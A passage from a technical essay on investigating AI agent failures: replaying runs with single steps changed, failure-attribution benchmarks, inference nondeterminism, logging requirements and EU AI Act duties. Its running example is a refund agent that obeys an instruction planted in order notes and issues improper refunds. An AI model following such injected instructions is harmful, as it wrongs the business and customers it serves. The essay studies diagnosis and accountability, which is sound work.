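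The scores can also depend on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) shows that three common methods select different examples as influential when only the order of the training data changes. An investigator should therefore use the scores to choose which examples to remove, then retrain with and without them if feasible. Li and colleagues consider repeated retraining infeasible for models with 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, even when the data in question is used only for fine-tuning.

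### Large and small contrasts

A ranking of prompts, weights and data also depends on how large a change each contrast makes. In another invented example, the agent again fails in 40% of replays, and the company tests two contrasts for the prompt and two for the weights.

| Candidate | Contrast | Failure rate | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Last week's version | 36% | 0.10 |
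| System prompt | A version that warns about planted instructions | 8% | 0.80 |
| Weights | The previous version of the model | 30% | 0.25 |
| Weights | A different company's model | 2% | 0.95 |

An engineer who compares the effect of restoring last week's prompt with that of switching to the other company's model would blame the weights. If they instead compared adding the new warning to the prompt with restoring the previous version of the model, they would blame the prompt. Both calculations would be correct. Dividing each result by the size of the change wouldn't settle which to blame, because a sentence in a prompt and a billion weights have no common unit of size.

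The contrasts are easier to compare if they all answer the same practical question. If the company wants to know which recent change led to the failure, it can return each part to the version before its last change. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs of changes to training data, feedback, learning methods and software, which would help identify those versions. The company can also compare the best available fix for each part to find out which repair would have prevented the failure. The warning in the prompt belongs in this second comparison because no earlier version of the prompt contained it.

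The agent must also still be able to do its job under each contrast. A model that refuses every request would never issue an improper refund, so using it as the contrast gives the current weights a PN of 1. Replaying some ordinary requests with each contrast would show whether the agent still works.

Parts that changed together may need testing together. Engineers often adjust a prompt to suit a particular model, so last week's prompt may work badly with this week's weights even if neither is faulty. With two versions each of the prompt, the weights and the filter, there are only eight combinations to replay. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI said that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination, according to Ezell and colleagues.

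## What does rerunning a failed agent with one step changed show?

Replaying a failed conversation with an older prompt or a different model tests the run as a whole. An engineer with a fifty-step trajectory also wants to know at which step the failure became likely, because that narrows her search to the text the agent had just read and the tool it was about to use. She can look for that step by reading the trajectory herself or asking a language model to read it. She can also restart the agent from a suspect step, change something there and see how the run ends.

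### Reading the transcript

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human annotators marked the *decisive error* in each log, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. On this benchmark, Who&When, the best method at the time picked the right step in only about 14% of cases.

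Accuracy has since improved. *RAFFLES* (2025), in which a language model repeatedly checks its own diagnosis, reached 52% on the benchmark's shorter, automatically generated logs and 28% on its longer, hand-crafted ones. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activations and got 45% and 33%. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Luna got 32% and 19% judging the logs step by step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that accuracy on Who&When does not rise consistently with model size.

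Some of the mistakes may be in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, rechecked 29 of the cases and considered the correct answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also attributes the low scores largely to benchmarks that assume a single cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, add that the usual logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they had read.

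*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead gets its labels by adding errors to successful runs. Its software replays a run exactly up to one step, injects an error there and lets the run continue to failure, so the researchers know where the error is. They made 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tested several methods on 1,251 of the text-based runs.

| Method | Right step |
|---|---|
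| Random choice | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole run at once | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 64% |
| ReCast, trained on other runs from this benchmark | 91% |

The 91% probably overstates how well ReCast would do on real failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found every injected error in one of the benchmark's agent systems and 95% in another, so the wording of an injected error must often reveal it. GPT-4.1 found 59% in the first system. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones.

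Even a perfect reader of the transcript could only predict what a different action would have led to. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly treats patterns across many logs as evidence that a candidate cause is plausible, and rerunning the agent as the way to test it.

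### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, the software behind the refund example, performs this test as follows.

1. For every step, record exactly what the agent could see (the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages), what it did, and what the tool returned.
2. Choose a step and keep all the agent's earlier actions as they were.
3. Change one thing at that step.
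4. Let the agent continue from there many times, and score each ending as good or bad.
5. Compare the share of bad endings with the original outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The investigator can choose among five changes, or interventions:

- **Resample:** the same model decides again from the same text.
- **Action:** the agent has to take a particular action.
- **Observation:** the tool returns something else.
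- **Context:** the agent sees an edited history.
- **Policy:** a different model takes over from this step onwards.

Moving text within a model's context can change its behavior even if the wording stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that placed the same wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in messages from users or tools. The placement changed how often models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who moves a planted instruction from the order notes to the customer's message may therefore be testing its position as well as its content.

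Someone also has to define a bad ending. Shah recommends a fixed rule, such as "an improper refund went out", because a language model acting as judge makes its own errors. The definition should be specific, because a replay that fails for an unrelated reason gives little information about the original failure. *VERSE* (2026), which shortens failed coding runs to find the steps that matter, accepts a shortened run only if it fails the same tests as the original.

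Shah's method for finding the responsible step is based on resampling. Resampling changes only the random draws, so it measures how much the outcome still depended on chance when the agent reached a given step. Suppose the refund agent always looks up the order, decides to give a refund in 30% of runs, and always carries out its decision.

| Step resampled | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
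|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because restarting from the lookup also reruns the agent's later choices, which gives it another chance to refuse the refund. Reruns that make new random draws for everything after the changed step (*fresh-noise replay*) can provably make a step look like a cause of the failure when it had no influence.

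Shah's solution is to name the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, because this is the last point at which deciding again could have rescued the run. Here, that step is the decision to refund. Its effect of 70 points in the table is its weak probability of necessity, which compares the decision with a fresh draw from the same agent.

The rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If 30% of reruns end in a refund, the 95% interval for the refund rate is about 15% to 52% with 20 reruns and 22% to 40% with 100. More reruns also make smaller effects detectable, which can change which step the rule selects as the cause. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of reversing its decision just before it calls the refund tool. In 20 reruns from that step, one would typically end without a refund, which is too few to exclude zero effect, so the rule would select the decision. In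 200 reruns, about ten would end without a refund, and the rule would select the tool call, although the agent and the failure are the same. Requiring a minimum effect size, chosen in advance, would prevent this.

Sometimes no step in the run is the likely cause of a failure. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the failure rate from each point in a run with the rate from the beginning. It examined 25 natural failures by agents built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on tasks such as refunds, calendars and email. In 13 of them, failure became more likely partway through, and seven gave unstable results. In the other five, the agent was already likely to fail before it had done anything, so the prompt, the weights or the tools are more likely causes than anything the agent did.

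The investigator can use the other interventions to find out why the agent chose to refund. For example, deleting the planted instruction and rerunning the agent from the beginning gives the failure rate without that instruction, which the investigator needs to calculate the bounds on PN.

### Steps that fail only together

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent leaks a confidential document only if it both attaches the wrong file and types an outside address. Each mistake happens 30% of the time, independently of the other, and both happened in the failed run. The investigator can keep either step as it was and let the agent redo the other.

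| Steps kept as they were | Runs that leak the document |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only one | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

Resampling from single steps gives confusing results. Restarting the agent from the attachment step also redoes the address step, and the leak rate falls by 91 percentage points. Restarting from the address step lowers it by 70. The two drops add up to 161 points, more than the 91 removed by redoing both steps, because both reruns redo the address step. The latest-step rule would identify only the address step as a cause.

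Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which divide the 91 points between the steps. Keeping the wrong attachment raises the leak rate from 9% to 30% if the address is free to change, and from 30% to 100% if the wrong address is also kept. The attachment's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 21 and 70 points, which is 45.5 points. The same calculation gives 45.5 points for the address.

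Shah tested the estimator on a synthetic model with this structure and a third step that had no effect. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They totaled 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. The first two rounded figures add up to 0.89, so the third step must have received about 0.02, a small error.

Trying every set of steps would take too many reruns, so Shah's software samples random orders in which to fix the steps one by one. For a run of 20 steps, a single order still involves 21 sets, which takes 420 reruns at 20 per set. The software stops when it reaches a budget and reports how uncertain the estimates are.

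Shapley values can also credit a step that only carried out an earlier decision, a mistake that the latest-step rule avoids. Forcing the call to the refund tool produces a refund even if the agent has just decided to refuse one. Forcing the decision to give a refund also produces one, because the agent then makes the call. Either step alone raises the refund rate from 30% to 100%, so each gets 35 points, half of the 70-point increase. An investigator should probably use Shapley values only for steps that are separate choices.

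Shah validated the two methods on just two synthetic models. In one, the middle of three steps is decisive, and the latest-step rule found it. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but not how often the software would find the right step in a long run by a real agent.

### Testing a repair

Resampling relies on the agent to produce an alternative action. Other tools write a better action and test whether the run then succeeds. For each step of a failed run, *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections, then replaces the step with each one and works out what would have followed. The step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

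CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%. The rate was 52% for school mathematics, 41% for programming, 22% for difficult web searches and 45% for medical browsing. For web searches and medical browsing, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the altered run would have succeeded, instead of rerunning the agent. They checked 30 of these repairs by hand for each benchmark and found that 91% of the predicted successes were right for web searches and 86% for medical browsing. Correcting for the wrong predictions lowers the repair rates to about 20% and 38%.

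The model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer but is told not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on web searches and 6 on medical questions, but rose by 6 on programming. An investigator can often say what an agent should have done about a refund, but may not know the right answer to a research question.

DoVer works with a whole team of agents and tests fewer steps.

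1. A language model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it suggests which agent and step went wrong.
3. It turns that diagnosis into an edited plan or a clearer instruction.
4. The software restores the saved state just before that step, makes the edit and runs the agents from there three times.

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction but make little or no further progress. If the agents don't follow the instruction, the test is usually inconclusive. The table leaves out the few diagnoses they considered partially validated.

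| Tasks | Edits tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 18% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 99 | 18% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| Other, easier GAIA questions | 63 | 28% | 35% | 24% | 29% |

On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49% of the reruns succeeded.

One refuted diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing that. Failed repairs like this one revealed a problem with the tools. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

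*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to correct the diagnosis. It targets silent failures, in which an agent finishes normally but gets the wrong answer. A language model picks a suspect step and writes a patch for it. The software reruns the agent with the patch, and the language model compares the failed and repaired runs before it names a step as the error. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same model for diagnosis, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool use.

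According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT inserts the patch as a message in the recorded conversation and reruns the agent at temperature 0. Its placebo and wrong-step controls can show whether almost any extra message would have rescued the run, but they use temperature 0.2, so they differ from the real test in randomness as well as in the message.

These controls matter because a rerun may succeed by luck. If the investigator changes something irrelevant, such as a comma in the order lookup, and the agent then makes all its later choices afresh, the chance of a false positive depends on how often an unchanged rerun would have succeeded.

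| Unchanged reruns that succeed | At least one success in three | At least two successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% |

The refund agent belongs in the second row because it refuses 70% of the time even with the planted instruction. CausalFlow's rule would nearly always identify the comma as a cause, and DoVer's usually would. The problem is much smaller for tasks the agent rarely completes, and it disappears if everything after the changed step is deterministic, as when CausalFlow reruns a corrected program.

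Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which the agents criticise and revise their final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failed cases. But those methods intervene at the end of a run, so they don't show how often the agents would have succeeded by trying again from the suspect step. Running the same number of unchanged replays from that step would measure this.

### A better action and a necessary one

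CausalFlow and DoVer test whether a better action at some step would have saved the run. Who&When uses the same idea to define a decisive error. PN instead compares the action the agent took with one specific alternative, and the two approaches can give different results.

CausalFlow might replace the order lookup with a lookup followed by a note that a manager must approve all refunds. The agent reads the note, no refund goes out, and the lookup scores 1. But looking up the order didn't help cause the refund, and the lookup has a PN of 0 when compared with an ordinary lookup worded slightly differently. The repair worked because it added a safeguard, which could have been added at almost any step before the payment.

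The call to the refund tool gives three different results, depending on the contrast:

- **A fresh draw from the same agent:** no effect, because the agent has already decided and makes the same call again.
- **No call at all:** a PN of 1, because no money goes out.
- **The best available action, such as asking a manager first:** a repair score of 1.

All three are correct, but the repair score is the hardest to interpret causally because it doesn't fix the alternative in advance. A step passes if the repairing model can find any change to it that would have helped, so a more capable model will find more "causes" in the same failed run. Giving the repairing model the right answer has a similar effect, since a hint at almost any step could rescue an agent that lacked the information.

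A repair can also be unsuccessful even if the step was necessary for the failure. The model may propose three poor corrections, or the agents may be unable to carry out a good one. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the step was unnecessary, and Ma and colleagues are right to keep inconclusive results separate from refuted ones.

They also found that several different edits could each repair the same run. This is awkward for a method meant to find the one responsible step, but it would be expected if the agents had several chances to recover. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replaying them, gives credit for an intervention that works, whether or not it is at the earliest cause of the failure.

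An engineer who wants to prevent the next bad refund may only need a repair that works. But to rank causes, she has to decide what to replace each step with before seeing the results, then compare the changed reruns with unchanged reruns from the same point.

### Training data and irreversible tools

All of these tools use models that are already trained, so none of them can test which training examples the failure depended on. Their step scores can't rank the training data among the causes, even when the model plainly learned the decisive step.

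Rerunning an agent can do harm when its tools have irreversible effects. Rerunning the refund agent a hundred times with the real payment system could send dozens of refunds. Shah excludes such tools, and Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on web research and mathematics, where repeating a step does little harm. A mock tool makes reruns safe, but someone has to program its responses to actions the agent never took in the original run.

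This limits the method where it would probably be most useful. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. In simulated customer-service tasks, each additional departure from the correct set of changes was associated with a reduction in the odds of success of up to 92% for an airline and 96% for a shop. These figures come from a statistical analysis of past runs, so they don't establish causation, but it would be surprising if such actions did not matter.

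An action that changes the world also complicates edits to the agent's history. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds one item and then mishandles the rest of the order. If the investigator deletes the refund from the history but leaves it in the order database, the agent will find a refund it has no record of making. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such a test measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart the agent from before the mistake or correct both the history and the database.

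Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 59% of the bugs when they began each one with a correct copy of the code, but only 37% when they had to continue from the code left by their earlier repairs.

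## Can the failed run be reproduced, and who must keep the records?

Rerunning an agent with one step changed tests that step only if everything else is as it was in the original run. Suppose an engineer restarts the refund agent just before its decision and changes nothing, but this time the agent refuses the refund. There are three possible reasons:

- **Sampling:** the serving software drew new random numbers to choose the agent's words.
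- **Numerical differences:** the same model gave slightly different scores to the same text.
- **The outside world:** something the agent depends on has changed, such as the order's status or whether a tool is working.

The engineer can rule out differences caused by random sampling by reusing the original random numbers, if somebody kept them. Ruling out differences caused by the model provider's computers depends on how the provider runs them, and ruling out differences in the agent's environment depends on how completely somebody saved it.

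### Eighty answers at temperature 0

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) isolates the numerical differences by using temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. Engineers at the AI company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

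The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10<sup>20</sup>. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute its scores, and the software divides this work among the parts of a processor.

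How the processor divides the work depends on the *batch*, the group of requests it handles together. Batches are larger when the service is busy, and a change in batch size can change the order of the additions. The refund agent's scores therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Thinking Machines found that, when a language model is writing text, this variation does not come from parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. The same batch always gives the same result, so a provider could in principle reproduce an old answer by resubmitting the whole batch, but it would have to keep the other customers' requests as well.

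The engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, or 42 after an improvement, compared with 26 for the usual software. Thinking Machines released its code, but a year later Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, still warned that a model's calculations are not reproducible by default. Even the corrected software may give different results on another type of processor or after an update.

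A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied, or when the random number falls very close to the boundary between them. This is rare for any one token but more likely over a long run. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a trajectory of 2,000 tokens would have an 18% chance of at least one change. Later tokens depend on the changed one, so the rest of the two runs can differ too.

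### A perfect copy that behaved differently

To replay an agent from the middle of a run, an engineer needs a saved copy of its surroundings, called a *snapshot*. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restored snapshot behaves like the original. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule for choosing each action, so that neither sampling nor rounding could interfere. The tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, and the rule was to retry after each failure.

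They took snapshots at 24 points, restored five copies of each with the original run's random seed, and let them continue. Every copy was byte-for-byte identical to its snapshot.

| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that differed from one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Copies that differed from the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after restoring the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

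A seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the software uses in order to decide whether each tool call fails. The original run had already used some of the list by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record the run's position in it. Each copy therefore started again near the top. The copies agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong place, and they differed from the original about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have.

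An engineer would have missed the problem if she had only compared restored copies of her snapshots or checked how the runs ended. The rule retried each call until it worked, so every run reached the same result. A real agent might instead respond to a failed lookup by apologising and passing the customer to a human. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often such differences change what a language model does.

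Repeating all the recorded actions from the beginning reproduced the original state in all 24 cases. This is safer than a snapshot if the actions are harmless to repeat, but it would send a second refund if the original run had already sent one.

Restoring a saved state can also fail without an error message. In another test environment, AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the saved database files back into place, but the program went on using the version in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

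They also tried to reproduce the output of a language model hosted by an outside company. They sent identical requests with the same seed, at a temperature of 1, and none of the four calls they could compare returned the original text. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 60%. The provider may also have ignored the seed, as its responses didn't show whether the seed was used. A company that rents its model should probably assume that it can't repeat a run exactly until it has tested this.

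### Showing that a replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's failure by replaying it should first report a *replay certificate*, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original. They found no certificate of this kind in the work on replaying failed agents, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer and REFLECT. What the certificate has to measure depends on the claim:

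- **Exact agreement:** with the same random numbers, the restored run repeats the original step by step. An investigator needs this for *shared-noise replay*, in which she changes one thing and reuses the original random numbers.
- **Statistical agreement:** restored runs fail about as often as live ones, within a margin chosen in advance. This is enough for fresh-noise replay, which only estimates failure rates.

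Statistical agreement takes many runs to establish. Suppose the refund agent issues refunds in 30% of 200 live test runs and 30% of 200 restored ones. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 9 percentage points either way, so restoring the agent could have changed its refund rate by that much. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 650 runs of each kind. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the disagreement between unchanged replays.

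An incident's original run happens only once. An investigator can compare an exact replay with the log word for word, but she can't learn the original failure rate from a single run. For a statistical certificate, she would have to stage similar conversations, take snapshots of them, and show that restored runs behave like the staged ones. The certificate would then cover the restoration method, and she would have to argue that the method also worked for the conversation that failed.

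The comparison also needs testing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered a single item, such as a counter or the last message, in their saved states 45 times, and their check caught every change. The same check had missed the random stream because it could only examine what the snapshot contained, so they want every certificate to include a comparison with a separate run of the original. They also want investigators to count failed restore attempts, because leaving them out would make the agreement look better than it was.

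### Twelve things to record

A failed run can only be replayed from saved records. Mahale lists twelve requirements for an AI agent's records and groups them into levels. Level 0 covers whatever records a company would file under the EU AI Act. The middle column applies the requirements to the refund agent.

| Requirement | For the refund agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: the run can be reconstructed** | | |
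| 1. Identity and order of steps | One ID for the conversation, a number for each step | Low |
| 2. Type of each step | The decision is a model call, the lookup a tool call | Low |
| 3. Content of each step | The customer's message, the order notes, the agent's replies | Grows with traffic |
| 4. A fixed rule for the outcome | "The refund exceeded the policy limit", with no AI judge | Low |
| **Level 2: the run can be replayed with a change** | | |
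| 5. Keyed random numbers | The draws behind the decision to refund | None if built in, impossible later |
| 6. Token probabilities | How likely each possible word was at each point | High |
| 7. Serving software and hardware | Model version, processor, whether batches affect results | Low |
| 8. Which tools are safe to repeat | The lookup is, the refund is not | Low |
| 9. What the tools read | The order record as it was at that moment | Grows with traffic |
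| **Level 3: others can challenge the findings** | | |
| 10. Logs kept as long as the documentation | Ten years instead of six months | A policy decision |
| 11. A complete record across companies | One shared ID for the shop, the model provider and the payment firm | Needs cooperation |
| 12. The direction of each effect, and how often a result was undefined | Whether a step made the refund more or less likely | Low |

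According to Mahale, most monitoring software already reaches level 1. An investigator with those records can read the whole trajectory but can't test what would have happened if one step had changed and the random draws had stayed the same.

She needs the fifth requirement for that. Ordinary software takes random numbers from a list in order, so each draw depends on how many came before it. If the original agent used 40 numbers before deciding to refund and an altered run uses 43, the decision gets different numbers, even if the alteration was unrelated to the refund. Mahale would instead calculate each number from a *key* made from the conversation's ID, the step and the number of the rerun. The decision then gets the same random numbers in both runs, whatever the agent wrote earlier.

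Engineers can build in a way to recover the software's random numbers at no extra cost, but they can't add it after a failure. The log records the words the software chose, but not the random numbers that selected them. In the refund model, for example, the decision reveals only that U<sub>D</sub> was below 0.30. A company that saved its seed could reconstruct the numbers if it also knew how many the software had already used. That count would be hard to determine for a service that draws from one list for many customers at once.

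The sixth requirement takes the most storage. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary each time it writes one. At two bytes each, the probabilities for a 2,000-token conversation take up 400 megabytes, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. Mahale would accept a summary, and thinks this is the requirement companies are most likely to try to weaken. Without the probabilities, an investigator can still estimate effects, but less precisely.

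Keeping the old model is probably a better use of storage than keeping the full probabilities, because running it on the recorded text reproduces them, apart from rounding differences. The weights of a 235-billion-parameter model take up about 470 gigabytes, as much as the full probabilities for about 1,200 conversations. None of the twelve requirements obliges anyone to keep the weights, or a machine that can run them. A company could record the exact model version, as the seventh requires, and delete that version the next month, after which nobody could replay the record.

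The shop that runs the refund agent could meet the requirements about steps, content and tools by itself. If it rents its model, the fifth, sixth and seventh requirements depend largely on the provider. No single company can meet the eleventh.

The eighth requirement is meant to keep a replay from repeating a real payment. The replay software must refuse to run an unsafe tool and record the refusal. If it silently substituted a made-up result, the investigator might mistake that result for something the real system had done.

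Nobody has yet tried to meet every requirement on the list, and Mahale reasoned about the costs but did not measure them. Good records make it possible to test a cause, but they don't guarantee that the answer is right.

### What EU law requires

Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that decides on loans would be. The table lists the duties that matter most for investigating a high-risk system, along with one that applies to general-purpose models. The dates reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

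| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Design the system to log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73(6) | Investigate serious incidents | August 2026, but perhaps not for existing systems |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | August 2026, but perhaps not for existing systems |
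| 55(1)(c) | Document and report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Already applies |

In each of the first three rows, the earlier date applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Lawmakers postponed these duties because technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready.

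Even when Article 12 applies, it will not require the records needed for a causal test. Mahale says the logs must serve three purposes: spotting risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping businesses that use the system monitor its operation. All three concern the system as a whole. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A lender's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing which retrieved document or tool result led to a refusal.

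The technical documentation has to explain how the system's components feed into one another. That explanation covers the lending agent in general but doesn't show what happened to a particular applicant. The documentation also lasts far longer than the logs, so if an applicant challenges a refusal after seven months, the lender may still have the documentation but no record of the decision.

*Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a six-month minimum that other laws, especially on personal data, can change. Banks and similar firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers have to keep only the logs they control, and Mahale notes that the same is true of businesses that use the system, so if several companies each hold part of a trajectory, none of them has to keep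 the whole. Mahale's proposal to store every conversation for ten years might conflict with data protection law, a question Mahale leaves open.

A technical standard could still require more detail. European standards bodies consulted on a draft standard for AI logging until August 2026, but the draft is not public. The European Commission asked them only to cover everything in Article 12, which does not specify what most logs must contain.

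### A duty to investigate, without the evidence

Article 73 comes closest to requiring a causal investigation. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within ten if someone died. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

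The provider must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the causes. This is less strict than NASA's rule against changing anything after a failure, because the provider doesn't need the authorities' agreement. The article restricts alterations made during an investigation but doesn't mention routine updates, which might replace the model or its prompt in the meantime. It also doesn't list any evidence that the provider must already have kept, so a company could begin its investigation the same day and find that its software had never saved the random numbers.

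Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. Mahale quotes it as covering the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". A lender could comply by explaining that the agent recommended a refusal and that an employee agreed because the applicant's income was too low. It would not have to find out why the agent recommended it. The duty also falls on the lender, which may know much less about the model than the company that built it.

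Mahale argues that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, so for about sixteen months companies must investigate incidents and explain decisions without having to keep logs. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same starting date. But two parts of the amending regulation make it doubtful that this gap exists in practice.

First, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they apply. Second, the European Union exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect. Apart from its bans on certain practices, the Act applies to the companies behind these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this means a lender could launch an agent today and have no duty under Article 73 or 86 unless somebody redesigned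 it after December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The courts may read these provisions differently, but for now the duties to investigate and explain probably bind very few companies.

Providers of general-purpose models have a clearer duty. act legal quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The root cause analysis described at the start comes from the Commission's template for these reports. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. So the companies that make the most powerful models already have to account for the causes of serious incidents, but the article covers only "relevant information"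 and doesn't require them to be able to replay the run.

The July regulation also lets the AI Office order some companies to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary for checking whether they comply with the Act. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. An order could stop a company from deleting the weights, prompts and logs behind a failure, but it couldn't recover random numbers that the company's software had discarded during the run.

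## What does necessity mean when the output was a random draw?

If nobody saved the random numbers used when an agent issued a bad refund, an investigator can replay the conversation many times with new ones. The *recurrence rate*, p, is the share of unchanged replays in which the agent issues the refund again. The *contrast failure rate*, q, is the same share when she replaces one candidate cause with its contrast, such as last week's prompt. She leaves the original run out of p because she chose this conversation for its failure.

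She decides which version runs in each replay, so nothing confounds the comparison, and the bounds for a perfect experiment apply:

max(0, (p − q) / p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q) / p)

If the contrast fails no more often than the original, subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives the width of the interval:

width = min(q, 1 − p) / p

No number of replays can determine PN exactly unless the failure always recurs (p = 1) or the contrast never fails (q = 0).

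### Three answers from the same replays

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the width is 0.8, and PN can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. We can see why by treating all the luck in a run as one random number between 0 and 1, with the agent paying out whenever the number is below 0.5. The replays show that with the old prompt it would pay out for 40% of numbers, but not which 40%.

| Coupling | When the old prompt would have paid out | PN |
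|---|---|---|
| Monotone | If the original number was below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Independent | If a new number, unrelated to the original, was below 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Opposed | If the original number was above 0.6 | 1.0 |

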